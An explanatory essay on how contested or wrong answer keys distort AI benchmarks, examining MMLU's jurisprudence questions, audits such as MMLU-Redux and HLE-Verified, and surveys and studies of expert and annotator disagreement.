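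This question comes from a quiz that accompanies a textbook by the legal theorist Raymond Wacks, who argued in 1984 that moral judges in apartheid South Africa should resign. John Dugard, a South African lawyer, published a reply arguing that they could do more good by staying. Both legal scholars knew the subject thoroughly, and a follower of Dugard might naturally see C as the most important argument against resigning.

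### Wrong keys and sound questions

Three of the keys are a different matter, because no expert would defend them.

One question is about why Hans Kelsen, an Austrian legal philosopher, called his theory of law "pure". Option C is that he separated law from religion, ethics, sociology and history. This is close to Kelsen's own explanation that he wanted to free the study of law from material that belonged to other fields, such as psychology, sociology and ethics. The answer key gives A, that he "purely discussed jurisprudence only". A generous reader could take A to be a garbled version of the same idea, but C states it far better, and both Kelsen scholars and critics of his theory would pick it.

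Another question is who said that natural law is based on human nature and an "inward need of living in society". The marked answer is Thomas Hobbes, who famously denied that people are naturally fit for society. The idea belongs to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who is option A.

The third question has no correct answer. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist, arranged legal relations in pairs, so that if one person has a right, for example, another has a duty. The test-taker must find the pair that contradicts this scheme, but the options are exactly Hohfeld's four pairs: right and duty, privilege and no-right, power and liability, and immunity and disability. The answer key gives power and liability, which even someone who knows the scheme perfectly could only guess.

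Most of the questions are much better than this. One asks what Nozick meant by the formula *r* × *H* for deciding how much punishment an offender deserves. The answer is the extent of the offender's responsibility multiplied by the harm done. Another asks which concept the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski thought the Trobriand Islanders organised their society around. The answer is reciprocity, and the other options are conflict, love and war. A reader who finds Nozick's formula absurd or disagrees with Malinowski can still answer both questions correctly.

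A question about the "best" description of a thinker's aim can still be sound if the thinker stated that aim. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, invented a case in which trapped cave explorers kill and eat a companion, and five fictional judges give conflicting opinions on it. In MMLU, the keyed answer for the best description of his objective is that he wanted to examine the central questions of legal and political philosophy. One distractor, that he wanted to criticise the role of judges when law and morality conflict, might tempt a reader who knows only the story. Fuller explained in a postscript that he had constructed the case to bring rival philosophies of law and government into focus, which supports the key.

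### Where the questions came from

Wacks's *Understanding Jurisprudence* was evidently the main Oxford University Press book that MMLU drew on for jurisprudence. At least 63 of the 108 question stems appear in the book's online quizzes. The MMLU test includes all 13 stems from the *Natural law and morality* quiz, including the questions about judges resigning, Devlin and the revival of natural law. It also includes 9 of the 13 from the *Theories of justice* quiz, and the Bentham question has the same four options in the same order in both.

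According to the publisher's page, *Understanding Jurisprudence 5e student resources*, the quizzes will "reinforce your reading" and give students immediate feedback. A question about the "most compelling" criticism of Llewellyn is harmless in such a quiz, because a student who disagrees with the key loses nothing and may learn something by rereading the chapter, whereas a model that disagrees with the key in MMLU loses a mark.

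The phrase "most powerful refutation" is part of the quizzes' distinct house style. It appears in the questions about Bentham's calculus and Devlin, and in at least three others that are not among the 108 in the test set: one on Bentham's case for codifying the law, in Oxford University Press' *Multiple choice questions*, one on the Scandinavian realist Karl Olivecrona, and one in Oxford University Press' *Modern legal positivism* on how officials identify valid law. The justice quiz even includes the question "What is the main objection to globalization?", which is also not in the test set.

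The origin of the other questions is less clear. Several have a blank where the name of a school of thought should go ("The ________ School") and appear alongside questions about product liability and American government, so they may come from an American business law course. Others ask who said things like "jurisprudence is the eye of law", with options such as Salmond, Holland and Paton. These look like they come from Indian law examinations, which rely heavily on those authors. The Kelsen question is probably one of them. It does not appear in the textbook's quiz on modern positivism, which has its own, much better question about Kelsen.

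More than half the test is based on one textbook, so a model that has absorbed the book's outlook could gain marks on many contestable questions at once. If the answer keys had come from a hundred legal philosophers, their leanings might have roughly cancelled out.

### Sorting the 108 questions

To estimate the contested share, a reader needs a rule that other people can apply and dispute. This one has three steps:

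1. If the key conflicts with the thinker's own work or a standard account of the subject, and no informed person would defend it, the key is wrong.
2. Otherwise, if the reader can name a second option, and also a text, theory or historical fact that could lead a competent expert to prefer it, the key is contestable.
3. Otherwise, the key is settled.

The second step is deliberately strict. A vague feeling that the question is subjective doesn't count, and neither does an objection to the key if every other option is worse. So the Devlin question is settled under the rule, even though its key misses Hart's real argument. Questions that assume American law without naming it are also settled if the context makes the assumption obvious.

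| Group | Questions | Share of the 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Settled key | 90 | 83.3% |
| Contestable key | 15 | 13.9% |
| Wrong key or no correct answer | 3 | 2.8% |

MMLU includes both versions of the natural law question, so it counts as two of the 15. The questions about Llewellyn, Bentham, fair play, relativism, Hart's gunman, Durkheim and resigning judges bring the total to nine. The next table lists the other six. Dworkin, who appears in it, was Hart's most influential critic, and the "rule of recognition" is Hart's name for the test that officials accept for identifying valid law.

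| Subject of the question | Key | Rival option | Why an expert might prefer the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Ronald Dworkin means by the "semantic sting" | The rule of recognition can't fully account for legal validity | Lawyers' arguments usually concern language | Dworkin was attacking the belief that people can argue sensibly about law only if they use the word by the same criteria |
| What Hart's remark that valid law needs moral scrutiny shows about positivism | There is no moral duty to obey an unjust law | Moral issues fall outside the official legal system | The remark separates validity from obedience, but it doesn't say that people may disobey every unjust law |
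| Why Derek Parfit opposes equality | Giving priority to the poor can increase equality | He rejects the idea of equality altogether | His "priority view" gives equality no value in itself |
| What people would choose in Rawls's thought experiment about a fair society | Wealth over a compassionate society | Equality over power | Rawls starts from equal shares and allows inequality only if the worst off gain |
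| The principal difference between Hobbes and Locke | Their accounts of life before the social contract | The role of law in society | Hobbes puts the sovereign above the law, while Locke binds government by it |
| What conflicts most with Catharine MacKinnon's view that sex inequality is about power | Political pressure can bring women equality | Men define women as different, so equality is out of reach | MacKinnon herself campaigned for equality through legislation |

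At least 13 of the 15 contestable questions come from the textbook's quizzes.

These counts rest on one reader's judgement. A stricter reader might decide that the rival answers to the last four questions in the table are weak, which would leave 11 contestable keys, or 10.2% of the test. A more lenient reader might add the Devlin question and three others: how readers misunderstand a saying of the legal historian Henry Maine, why critics call John Austin a "naive empiricist", and why many critical race theorists distrust ideas such as neutrality. That would make 19, or 17.6%. The count of three wrong keys is much less likely to change, because a reader can check those keys against the thinkers' work.

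A more basic limit of close reading is that a good argument for a rival option shows that an expert *could* reject the keyed answer, but not how many would. Nearly all legal philosophers might choose the keyed answer about Bentham, if only because the alternatives are so poor, and they might split evenly over Hart's gunman. Close reading can't distinguish these cases, even though they distort a score to very different degrees.

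The counts still give a sense of scale. Ames, Boyd and Cole, who are equally knowledgeable, would do slightly worse here than on the hypothetical test because three of the keys are wrong. Each would get the 90 settled questions right, lose the marks on the Kelsen and Grotius questions, and gain a quarter of a mark on average by guessing on the Hohfeld question. Ames, who sides with the key on half the contestable questions, would average 90.5%, while Boyd would average 97.5% and Cole 83.6%. A score of 91% on this subset could therefore come from a model that knows jurisprudence as well as these experts do, or from one that has real gaps but whose answers happen to match the textbook's opinions.

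### Philosophy and moral disputes

MMLU's philosophy and moral disputes subsets may have fewer questions of this kind. The sample questions on Moore and Kamm both have answers that can be checked against those philosophers' writings. Two examples are weak evidence, though, and many of the jurisprudence questions would have looked just as sound.

Model results hint at a problem with at least one question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Disputes* records how 144 models, mostly older open ones, did on 346 questions from that subset. The best model got 80.3% of them right. On one question, only 3% of the models chose the key, far fewer than guessing would produce, so the models shared a strong bias toward something else. A contestable key could cause that, but so could a wrong key or a distractor that fools weak models. The success rate alone can't show which explanation is right, and the release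 doesn't include the wording of the questions.

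## What audits by re-checking the answers found

A close reading of 108 questions depends on one reader's judgement, and few people would do the same for a whole benchmark. Auditors divide the work among a team, whose members check the answer keys against textbooks, published research or their own calculations. Gema and colleagues did this for a sample from every subject in MMLU. They judged all 100 of the philosophy questions they checked to be sound, and 99 of 100 in jurisprudence, where the close reading found 15 contestable keys and three wrong ones. The way the auditors worked explains most of this discrepancy.

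### Re-checking 5,700 MMLU questions

Fourteen of the paper's authors reviewed 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, with the answer key visible. For each question, they judged first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option matched the key. The instructions encouraged them to search the web for the question's exact wording. Annotators who found the original quiz looked at its answer, then used their own expertise to decide whether to accept MMLU's key. If the search failed, they looked for support in sources such as textbooks and government websites. They could tag a question "Expert" if they were still unsure.

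Gema and colleagues published the result as MMLU-Redux. Their counts for the 57 subjects add up to 338 faulty questions out of 5,700, or 5.9%. The estimate for all of MMLU, 6.49%, is higher because it weights each subject by its size. Professional law is by far the largest subject, with 1,534 questions, and 18 of the 100 in its sample were faulty. On these figures, professional law accounts for about 30% of all the faulty questions in MMLU.

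| Subject | Sound | Unclear question | Unclear options | No correct answer | Several correct answers | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jurisprudence | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral scenarios | 97 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moral disputes | 96 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Business ethics | 86 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Professional law | 82 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
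| Virology | 43 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 33 |

The faults in the ethics subjects come mostly from missing information rather than from the ethics itself. In business ethics, several questions originally asked readers to pick out the correct statements from a list, but MMLU kept only the last statement. Three moral disputes questions refer to something the reader can't see, such as "Ashford's article". The three faulty moral scenarios leave out background needed to decide whether the narrator did wrong. In the table's first four subjects, the annotators flagged eight of 400 questions, seven as unclear and one for a wrong key, and none because experts might dispute the answer.

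Faulty questions also affected rankings. When Gema and colleagues left them out of the virology sample, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 57% to 93%, and from 16th place to joint first. They also highlight a fall in GPT-4's human sexuality score from 91% to 43%, but this can't be right, because a model that got only 43% of the 83 sound questions right could score at most 53% on the full 100.

### Why philosophy came out clean

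If an annotator sees that the key is B and then finds a quiz page that also gives B, she has confirmed that MMLU's compilers copied the answer correctly, but not that a specialist who had never seen the quiz would choose B. The annotators could find no source for several of the philosophy questions, so they had to look for supporting evidence elsewhere. That doesn't help much when the key is contested, because a respectable reading of Hume and its rival usually both have plenty of published support.

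The scheme has no category for disputed answers. The closest is "several correct answers", which Gema and colleagues illustrate with an option that is a synonym of the keyed answer. An annotator who thought B was the better answer and C was defensible would therefore probably have marked the question as sound. The "Expert" tag might have caught some of these cases, but the published counts have no column for it. The six published columns add up to 100 in every subject, so every question was counted as either sound or faulty.

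Jurisprudence allows a direct test of the method because a sample of 100 leaves out only eight of the subject's 108 questions. The sample must have included at least seven of the 15 keys that the close reading judged contestable, and the expected number is about 14. The annotators flagged only one question, for unclear options. The keys to the Kelsen and Grotius questions are plainly wrong, and the chance that a random sample left out both questions is 8/108 × 7/107, or about 0.5%. The annotators therefore almost certainly passed at least one key that a legal theorist would have rejected immediately.

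Sampling adds a little more doubt about philosophy, though much less than the missing category does. If seven of MMLU's 311 philosophy questions had faults that the annotators would recognise, a random sample of 100 would still miss all seven about 6% of the time.

A second opinion on each question might have exposed some of the disputes. Gema and colleagues compared three annotators' verdicts, but only in five subjects, all of them with many faults. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

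κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the two people agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each person gave verdicts at random but in the same proportions as before. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. When judging only whether a question was faulty, the annotators reached 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but only 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. The human sexuality questions include some that Gema and colleagues call highly subjective or speculative, such as one about the sexuality of Alexander the Great.

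The five subjects did not include philosophy, jurisprudence, moral disputes or moral scenarios. Kappa would not have helped with philosophy anyway, because when two annotators pass every question, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0. Annotators who agree that every key is acceptable might also have chosen different answers if they had not seen the keys.

### The missing jurisdiction in professional law

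The annotators came closest in professional law to recording disputes over interpretation. Gema and colleagues write that legal principles are interpretative by nature, so there is "often no definitive ground truth".

Not stating the American jurisdiction is a separate fault, because the correct answer can depend on the state or country. In a hypothetical case, a cyclist who was 10% to blame for a collision sues the driver, who was 90% to blame. In California she can recover 90% of her losses. In Virginia she normally gets nothing, because the state still bars claims by people whose own negligence contributed to the accident. An English court would reduce her damages, as in California.

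An instruction to candidates for the American bar deals with most of this. On the multiple-choice part of the examination, they must apply "generally accepted fundamental legal principles" unless a question specifies otherwise, according to the rule quoted in H2O's *Tanaka Criminal Law Casebook*. The National Conference of Bar Examiners' *Instructions for taking MEE* (2023) sets the same standard for essays in states that use the uniform examination. MMLU has law questions in the same style but no such instruction.

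Unlike a dispute about what Hume meant, this fault could mostly be fixed by adding the instruction. The cyclist would then recover reduced damages, because that is the rule in most states. Where the states are evenly split, "generally accepted" doesn't determine an answer, so the question would have to name a state.

The 18 faulty questions in the sample don't measure how common this problem is. All the professional law questions are based on American law, and strict annotators could have failed nearly all of them for not stating this. These annotators passed 82, so in most cases they must have overlooked the omission or considered it harmless. It often is harmless for an American-trained model, which also defaults to American law.

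In professional law, models matched the answer key about as often on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the test. Another possible explanation is that 11 of the 18 faulty questions had several correct answers, and the keyed answer can still be one of them. A model that knows the law would match such a key fairly often, even if it had never seen the test.

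### Humanity's Last Exam

Unlike MMLU, HLE consists of newly written questions, supplied by nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, and the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%, or about 225 questions, the same share as physics. Only 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options. The rest ask for a short exact answer, and a contested answer key affects their scoring just as badly.

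The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam told contributors to avoid subjective interpretations. But they accepted only questions that the leading models of the time had failed, and this kind of filter raises the share of questions with faulty keys. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the roughly 13,000 questions that the models failed went to human reviewers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, those reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The article reports an audit by FutureHouse, which judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers to be incorrect or misleading based on published research.

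For HLE-Verified, released in February 2026, Zhai and colleagues re-checked the whole benchmark. In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and the accompanying explanation. Several models also tried each question eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision, accepting a question only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the answer were correct. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, models suggested others, and in-house experts chose among the proposals or combined them.

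| Outcome | Questions | Share of HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as published | 668 | 26.7% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 45.7% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 27.6% |

Some of the 1,143 repairs in the middle row changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the row isn't a count of wrong answers. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how many repairs changed the question's wording or answer. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on the text-only questions with such changes and 9.95 points across all the text-only questions. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only set, and most other models' scores give nearly the same share. If that share held for all 2,500 questions, about 650 would have a faulty question or answer.

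All seven models in the published results table scored higher after the repairs. On the full text-only set, the gains ranged from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro (40.4% to 48.2%) to 11.5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 (24.9% to 36.4%). On the changed questions alone, every model gained between 30 and 40 points. The full-set ranking stayed the same, except that Claude Opus 4.5 moved ahead of Qwen3-Max, with which it had been tied.

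Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on the team that develops the Qwen models, so they were correcting a test used to evaluate their own company's products. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than most of its rivals. It seems a more serious concern that models proposed some of the new answers. If experts leaned towards those proposals in doubtful cases, the repaired keys would agree with models a little too often, and some of the rise in scores could come from that.

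### What "uncertain" means

Repairs were limited to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Zhai and colleagues put questions that rest on "subjective conventions" in the uncertain set, so the repairs provide very little evidence about philosophy or history.

The verdicts vary by field. Among the questions that did not pass the first stage, reviewers found 36.8% of the mathematics answers and 38.2% of the biology and medicine answers wrong. In the humanities and social sciences, they accepted fewer than 30% of the answers and left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters undecided, so they can have found only a small share wrong. They marked almost none of the explanations in those subjects as invalid.

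The reviewers mostly had degrees in the five technical fields, and they could mark a question as uncertain because nobody on the team had the right knowledge, so this uncertainty does not always reflect disagreement among experts. One of HLE's published examples asks for a translation of the Palmyrene script on a Roman tombstone. A chemist could only mark that question as uncertain, but two specialists in ancient Aramaic might agree on the answer within minutes.

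Physics was one of the five fields, and the team included people trained in it, but its results looked much more like those for the humanities than those for mathematics. Reviewers accepted only 30.0% of the physics questions that reached this point as well-posed, and they left most of the others undecided. The low rate is unlikely to mean that most difficult physics problems depend on taste.

The dataset could help separate the causes. Zhai and colleagues labeled each uncertain question with the source of its uncertainty, and they list unresolved disagreement among experts as one reason for putting a question in the set. Counting those cases among the humanities questions would give a rough first estimate of how many contested keys HLE contains. The estimate would probably be too low, because reviewers who can't follow a question can't disagree about its answer.

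### Physicists check the same benchmark

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), most of them physicists at Durham University, needed reliable HLE physics questions for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of whether models can spot errors in written reasoning. From 228 questions, they kept the 99 that had no image, asked for an exact answer and required several steps of physical reasoning. They found that 16 of the 99 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible, and reported these to HLE's organisers.

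They set aside nine of the 99 questions for a pilot study and later dropped another 11. Some of the 11 contradicted themselves or made no physical sense. Three described imaginary universes without giving enough rules to determine an answer. Others had more than one defensible answer, so they were contested in the same sense as the jurisprudence questions.

One of the contested questions uses Basquin's law, an equation that relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives. The solver has to choose a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumes 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard in the published literature. In Basquin's law, stress is proportional to the number of cycles raised to a small negative power. If that power is −0.1, a plausible value for a metal, changing from 10 million cycles to 1 million raises the permitted stress by a factor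 of 10^0.1, or about 26%. A model that chooses 1 million is marked wrong even if the rest of its working is correct.

A question writer can fix this question by stating the limit. Adding a number would not settle "Which is the strongest objection to utilitarianism?", so a contested answer key in physics is usually easier to fix than one in philosophy.

The physicists kept 79 of the 90 questions in their main study, so they reached a usable answer for about 88% of them. This figure isn't quite comparable with those from HLE-Verified, because the physicists had already removed the kinds of question they didn't need, while the HLE-Verified percentages leave out everything that passed the first stage. Even so, the difference suggests that much of the uncertainty about physics in HLE-Verified came from a shortage of specialists or time. A similar review by philosophers and historians might also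 shrink the uncertain set in their subjects, though probably by less.

### Hiding the key or adding a category

Auditors who can see the answer key are good at finding answers that nobody would defend, such as the wrong labels in virology. But they can't estimate the share of contested answers, because a reviewer who checks whether an answer is acceptable will accept a defensible one even if she would have chosen another. A low fault rate is therefore evidence of careful copying and clear wording, but only weak evidence that experts would have agreed on the answers.

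*HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict what a given character would do, used both methods on the same questions. Three experts who could not see the key answered 176 questions. Their choices matched the key 96.4% of the time on average, but all three matched it on only 157 questions (89.2%). On each of the other 19, one of the three chose a different answer. A fourth expert then compared the key with the other options for those 19 questions and approved the key's answer in every case.

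The fourth expert may well have been right, since two of the other three had picked the answer in the key each time. But if the makers had used only that last step, they would have reported 176 sound questions and no disagreement.

Another remedy is to give reviewers a category for disputes. *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of twelve models on medical questions, used a category that MMLU-Redux lacks, for questions where the key is correct but another option is equally defensible. The auditor checked 612 questions, most of them ones that the models had disagreed on or got wrong, and had to choose its own answer before rating the key. It flagged 136 questions, and a second review upheld 125 of the flags. Leaving out those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two or three points and barely changed the ranking.

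The auditor, however, was also a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight chose the same wrong option. The auditor's flag stood in 59 of these cases, and in 45 its own answer matched theirs. The models may have been right about the medicine, or the auditor may interpret questions as other language models do. The researchers released the flagged questions so that clinicians could decide.

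To save time, Vendrow and colleagues inspected only the questions that at least one model had got wrong, and they point out that this gives a lower bound on the number of faults. If every model interprets an ambiguous question the same way as its author, auditors using this method won't inspect it. They could miss many such questions in philosophy, where models have probably read many of the same textbooks as the people who write the questions.

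## How far experts agree: surveys and blind answering

Surveys can roughly estimate what share of experts would choose the keyed answer if they answered for themselves. This share, which close reading and audits with the key visible do not reveal, gives an estimate of *a*, the rate of agreement with the key on contested items.

### What philosophers accept

David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the research index PhilPapers, surveyed philosophers online in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 people, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Most of those invited held regular faculty posts in English-speaking countries, and the rest worked elsewhere but published in English. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least ten of 60 more specialised ones. Respondents could accept a position, lean towards it, or give some other answer. They could also endorse more than one position,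 so the figures for a question can add up to more than 100%.

| Question | Share who accept or lean towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Which theory of ethics? | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6%, other 18.2% |
| Moral realism or anti-realism? | Realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1%, other 11.8% |
| Legal positivism? | Non-positivism 45%, positivism 39.5%, other 16% |
| May people eat meat and animal products? | Both 48.0%, animal products but not meat 26.5%, neither 18.4%, other 9.9% |
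| Which argument for God's existence is strongest? | Cosmological 20.9%, design 17.7%, pragmatic 14.2%, moral 9.4%, ontological 8.9%, other 25.2% |

Roughly, virtue ethics starts from good character, deontology from duties and rights, and consequentialism from the results of actions. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes.

Suppose a test asks whether legal positivism is true and the key is yes. About 40% of the philosophers who answered the law question would be marked correct, compared with 50% from random guessing. Excluding those who gave some other answer raises the figure only to 47%. If the key to a three-option ethics question were consequentialism, about 31% would match it, compared with 33% from random guessing.

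The question about God resembles the "most powerful refutation" items in MMLU's jurisprudence subset. The most popular answer was the cosmological argument (roughly, that the universe must have a cause or explanation), but only 21% of respondents would agree with an answer key that marked it correct. Some philosophers refused to rank the arguments, which a test-taker can't do, but even among those who picked exactly one, only 30% chose the cosmological argument.

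These percentages are rough estimates of *a* for experts in general. About 1,120 respondents saw the law question, and about 45% of them skipped it or said they didn't know the issue well enough. Legal theorists might divide differently. The survey as a whole over-represented specialists in metaphysics and epistemology and under-represented women, but correcting for field and gender moved most results by less than three percentage points.

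The disagreements seem to last. Bourget and Chalmers ran an earlier survey in 2009, and among philosophers who answered both surveys, the net change on most positions was under two percentage points. Individuals could have changed their minds in opposite directions, but the profession was not moving towards agreement on most of these questions.

Philosophers' opinions also don't fall neatly into a few schools. In the 2020 data, ten well-chosen answers accounted for only about 12% of the variation in responses. So on a broad philosophy test, an expert who loses a mark over free will may well gain one over personal identity. Gains and losses are much less likely to balance out on a narrow test, where ten items may all depend on whether consequentialism is true.

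### Questions about who held what

None of these splits affects an item about what a thinker clearly said, since an atheist can know that Aquinas gave a version of the cosmological argument. But the survey also asked how to read some famous philosophers, and respondents were divided. 54.9% favoured reading Hume as a naturalist and 36.5% as a sceptic. 45.4% thought Kant was describing one world in two ways, while 34.9% thought he believed in two worlds. Not all respondents were historians of philosophy, so some of this disagreement may reflect limited knowledge. Still, if an item asked which of these views Kant held, its answer would be disputed even with "according to Kant" in the stem.

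### Judges and the same legal question

Figures on how often lawyers agree when they answer the same legal question separately are harder to find. In a 1974 study for the Federal Judicial Center, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave fifty American federal judges identical case files and asked what sentence they would impose. In one extortion case, the answers ranged from three to twenty years in prison. But judges had wide discretion over sentences then, so they could choose different terms without disagreeing about the law.

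Split decisions by appeal courts show that experts can disagree even when they have the same text and hear the same arguments. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a man who tried to trade a gun for cocaine had "used" a firearm, under a statute that adds prison time for doing so during a drug crime. Six justices thought he had. The other three thought the statute covered only use as a weapon.

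Three Supreme Court justices would have lost a mark on an item that asked whether the man in *Smith* had used the gun. All the justices would give the same answer to "What did the Court hold in *Smith*?" Courts, unlike philosophers, can settle a question for practical purposes, and an item writer can base the correct answer on the ruling.

The Court's voting record would greatly exaggerate disagreement about ordinary law, though. The Court often takes cases because lower courts have already disagreed, and few people would litigate a question with an obvious answer.

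### Disagreement that more people don't remove

Researchers in language processing have studied disagreement on a much larger scale, mostly among people without special training. The usual task is natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Dataset builders used to collect a few judgements per pair of sentences and keep the majority answer, assuming the rest were mistakes.

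Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested that assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019). They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 crowd workers to rate each pair on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed careless raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

If the raters agreed on one answer and differed only through random error, the ratings for a pair should form a single bell curve. The researchers fitted two models to part of the ratings, one with a single curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of pairs the more flexible model found a second group containing more than a fifth of the ratings. The extra groups generally helped to predict the held-back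 ratings. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

In a separate experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people saw two words, 0.41 when they saw two sentences, and 0.56 when they saw a paragraph followed by a sentence. Raters mostly agreed that "boating" might or might not involve picnicking, but were divided after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain some of the extra variance. But fatigue alone should not split people into distinct groups, and the evidence for such groups was stronger with sentences or paragraphs than with single words. A longer story in an ethics item may therefore give readers more to disagree about, unless it also specifies the standard they should apply.

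For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 judgements on each of 4,645 examples. They took about two-thirds of the examples from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing ones on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. With 100 annotators, the majority answer changed for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI ones. Those changes alone amount to 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MNLI one.

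Some of the apparent disputes disappeared in the larger group of 100 annotators. One example describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators had said it follows that she is listening to music, but 93 of the 100 said that it might or might not be true. Annotators remained divided on other examples. In one, a person glides at sunrise with a huge parachute attached, and the second sentence says that the person is "falling to safety". The 100 annotators split evenly between thinking this followed and thinking it was left open.

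Nie and colleagues recruited another 100 people to label a sample of the examples and test how stable the larger panel's answers were. On the MNLI sample, the new majority matched the first panel's majority 86% of the time but the original label only 66%. A panel of 100 is clearly better than a panel of five, but its majority can still change when opinion is nearly even.

These experiments are out of date as tests of AI, because the models in ChaosNLI, such as BERT and RoBERTa, date from 2018 and 2019. Those models got about 90% of the high-agreement examples right and about 50% of the most disputed ones. Research on disagreement has continued, and *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that systems should detect ambiguous sentences, write out a clear version of each reading, and judge each version separately.

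The results don't carry over directly to expert knowledge. Most people have no professional training in questions such as whether swatting is forceful, and the instructions in these studies let them use their own judgement. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that a single answer may suit examinations of well-defined knowledge. But the experiments do show that disagreement can be a stable property of a question, one that would recur with new participants.

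### Blind and sighted review of the same items

Three experts answered 176 of *HEART-Bench*'s questions about fictional characters without seeing the answer keys. On 19 questions, exactly one expert disagreed with the key. An adjudicator who could see the keys then approved all 19.

A sighted review by a language model was even less informative. The researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 all 673 items with their keys, told it not to assume the keys were correct, and asked it to flag any item on which another option was equally defensible. It flagged none. The same model had earlier selected the distractors, so it was reviewing its own choices.

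The blind answers are more informative because of how the dissents are distributed across items. Of the three experts' 528 answers, 19 (3.6%) differed from the answer key. If each of these were an independent slip, about 18 items would have one dissenter and fewer than one would have two or three. In fact, 19 items had one dissenter and none had more, so independent slips would explain the results well.

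If an item were evenly contested, with experts choosing between two defensible options as if by tossing a coin, at least two of the three would reject the key half the time. If the sample had contained five such items, the chance of never seeing two or more dissenters would be only (½)⁵, or about 3%. The sample therefore probably contained very few evenly split items, and the adjudicator's decisions look reasonable. Approval from reviewers who could see the key would not have been enough to support that conclusion.

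High agreement may be partly due to the answer options. When the benchmark's builders were choosing the reference answers, three other experts compared three responses written for the same character. All three experts chose the same response and accepted it without changes in only about a third of the cases that were kept. The finished items use responses written for *other* characters as distractors, which should make the best answer easier to find.

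### Recovering a key from agreement

Blind answers can also help when nobody has a trustworthy answer key. According to the University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?*, a researcher who loses the key to a test can, under certain conditions, recover it from the answers of knowledgeable people. Anthropologists often start without a key, since they don't know the right answers about a culture or which informants know them.

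In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both the answer key and each informant's competence from the informants' answers. They assume that one key applies to everybody, that people answer independently, and that the questions are about equally difficult. In their model, each informant *i* knows the answer to any question with probability *D*ᵢ, called competence, and otherwise guesses among *L* options.

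Two informants will certainly match when both know the answer, which happens with probability *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ. If at least one of them is guessing, they match with probability 1/*L*. So the expected share of matching answers is:

*M*ᵢⱼ = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*

Rearranging gives *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = (*LM*ᵢⱼ − 1)/(*L* − 1). The researcher can observe *M*, so each pair of informants yields one product of competences.

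Three informants are enough to work out each one's competence from these products. If, on a four-option test, Ann and Ben give the same answer 79% of the time, Ann and Cat 58.75%, and Ben and Cat 55%, the products of each pair's competences are 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. Multiplying the two products that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence, 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81. Ann's competence is therefore 0.9, Ben's is 0.8 and Cat's is 0.5. With more informants, usually no set of competences fits all the products exactly, so the researcher looks for the set that fits best.

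The next step is to estimate the answer key, giving more weight to competent informants. If Ann, the best informant, chooses B on some item while Ben and Cat choose C, her answer multiplies the odds of B by 37. Ben's answer multiplies the odds of C by 17 and Cat's by 5, or 85 together. If all four options were equally likely at the start, C has a probability of about 69% and B about 30%.

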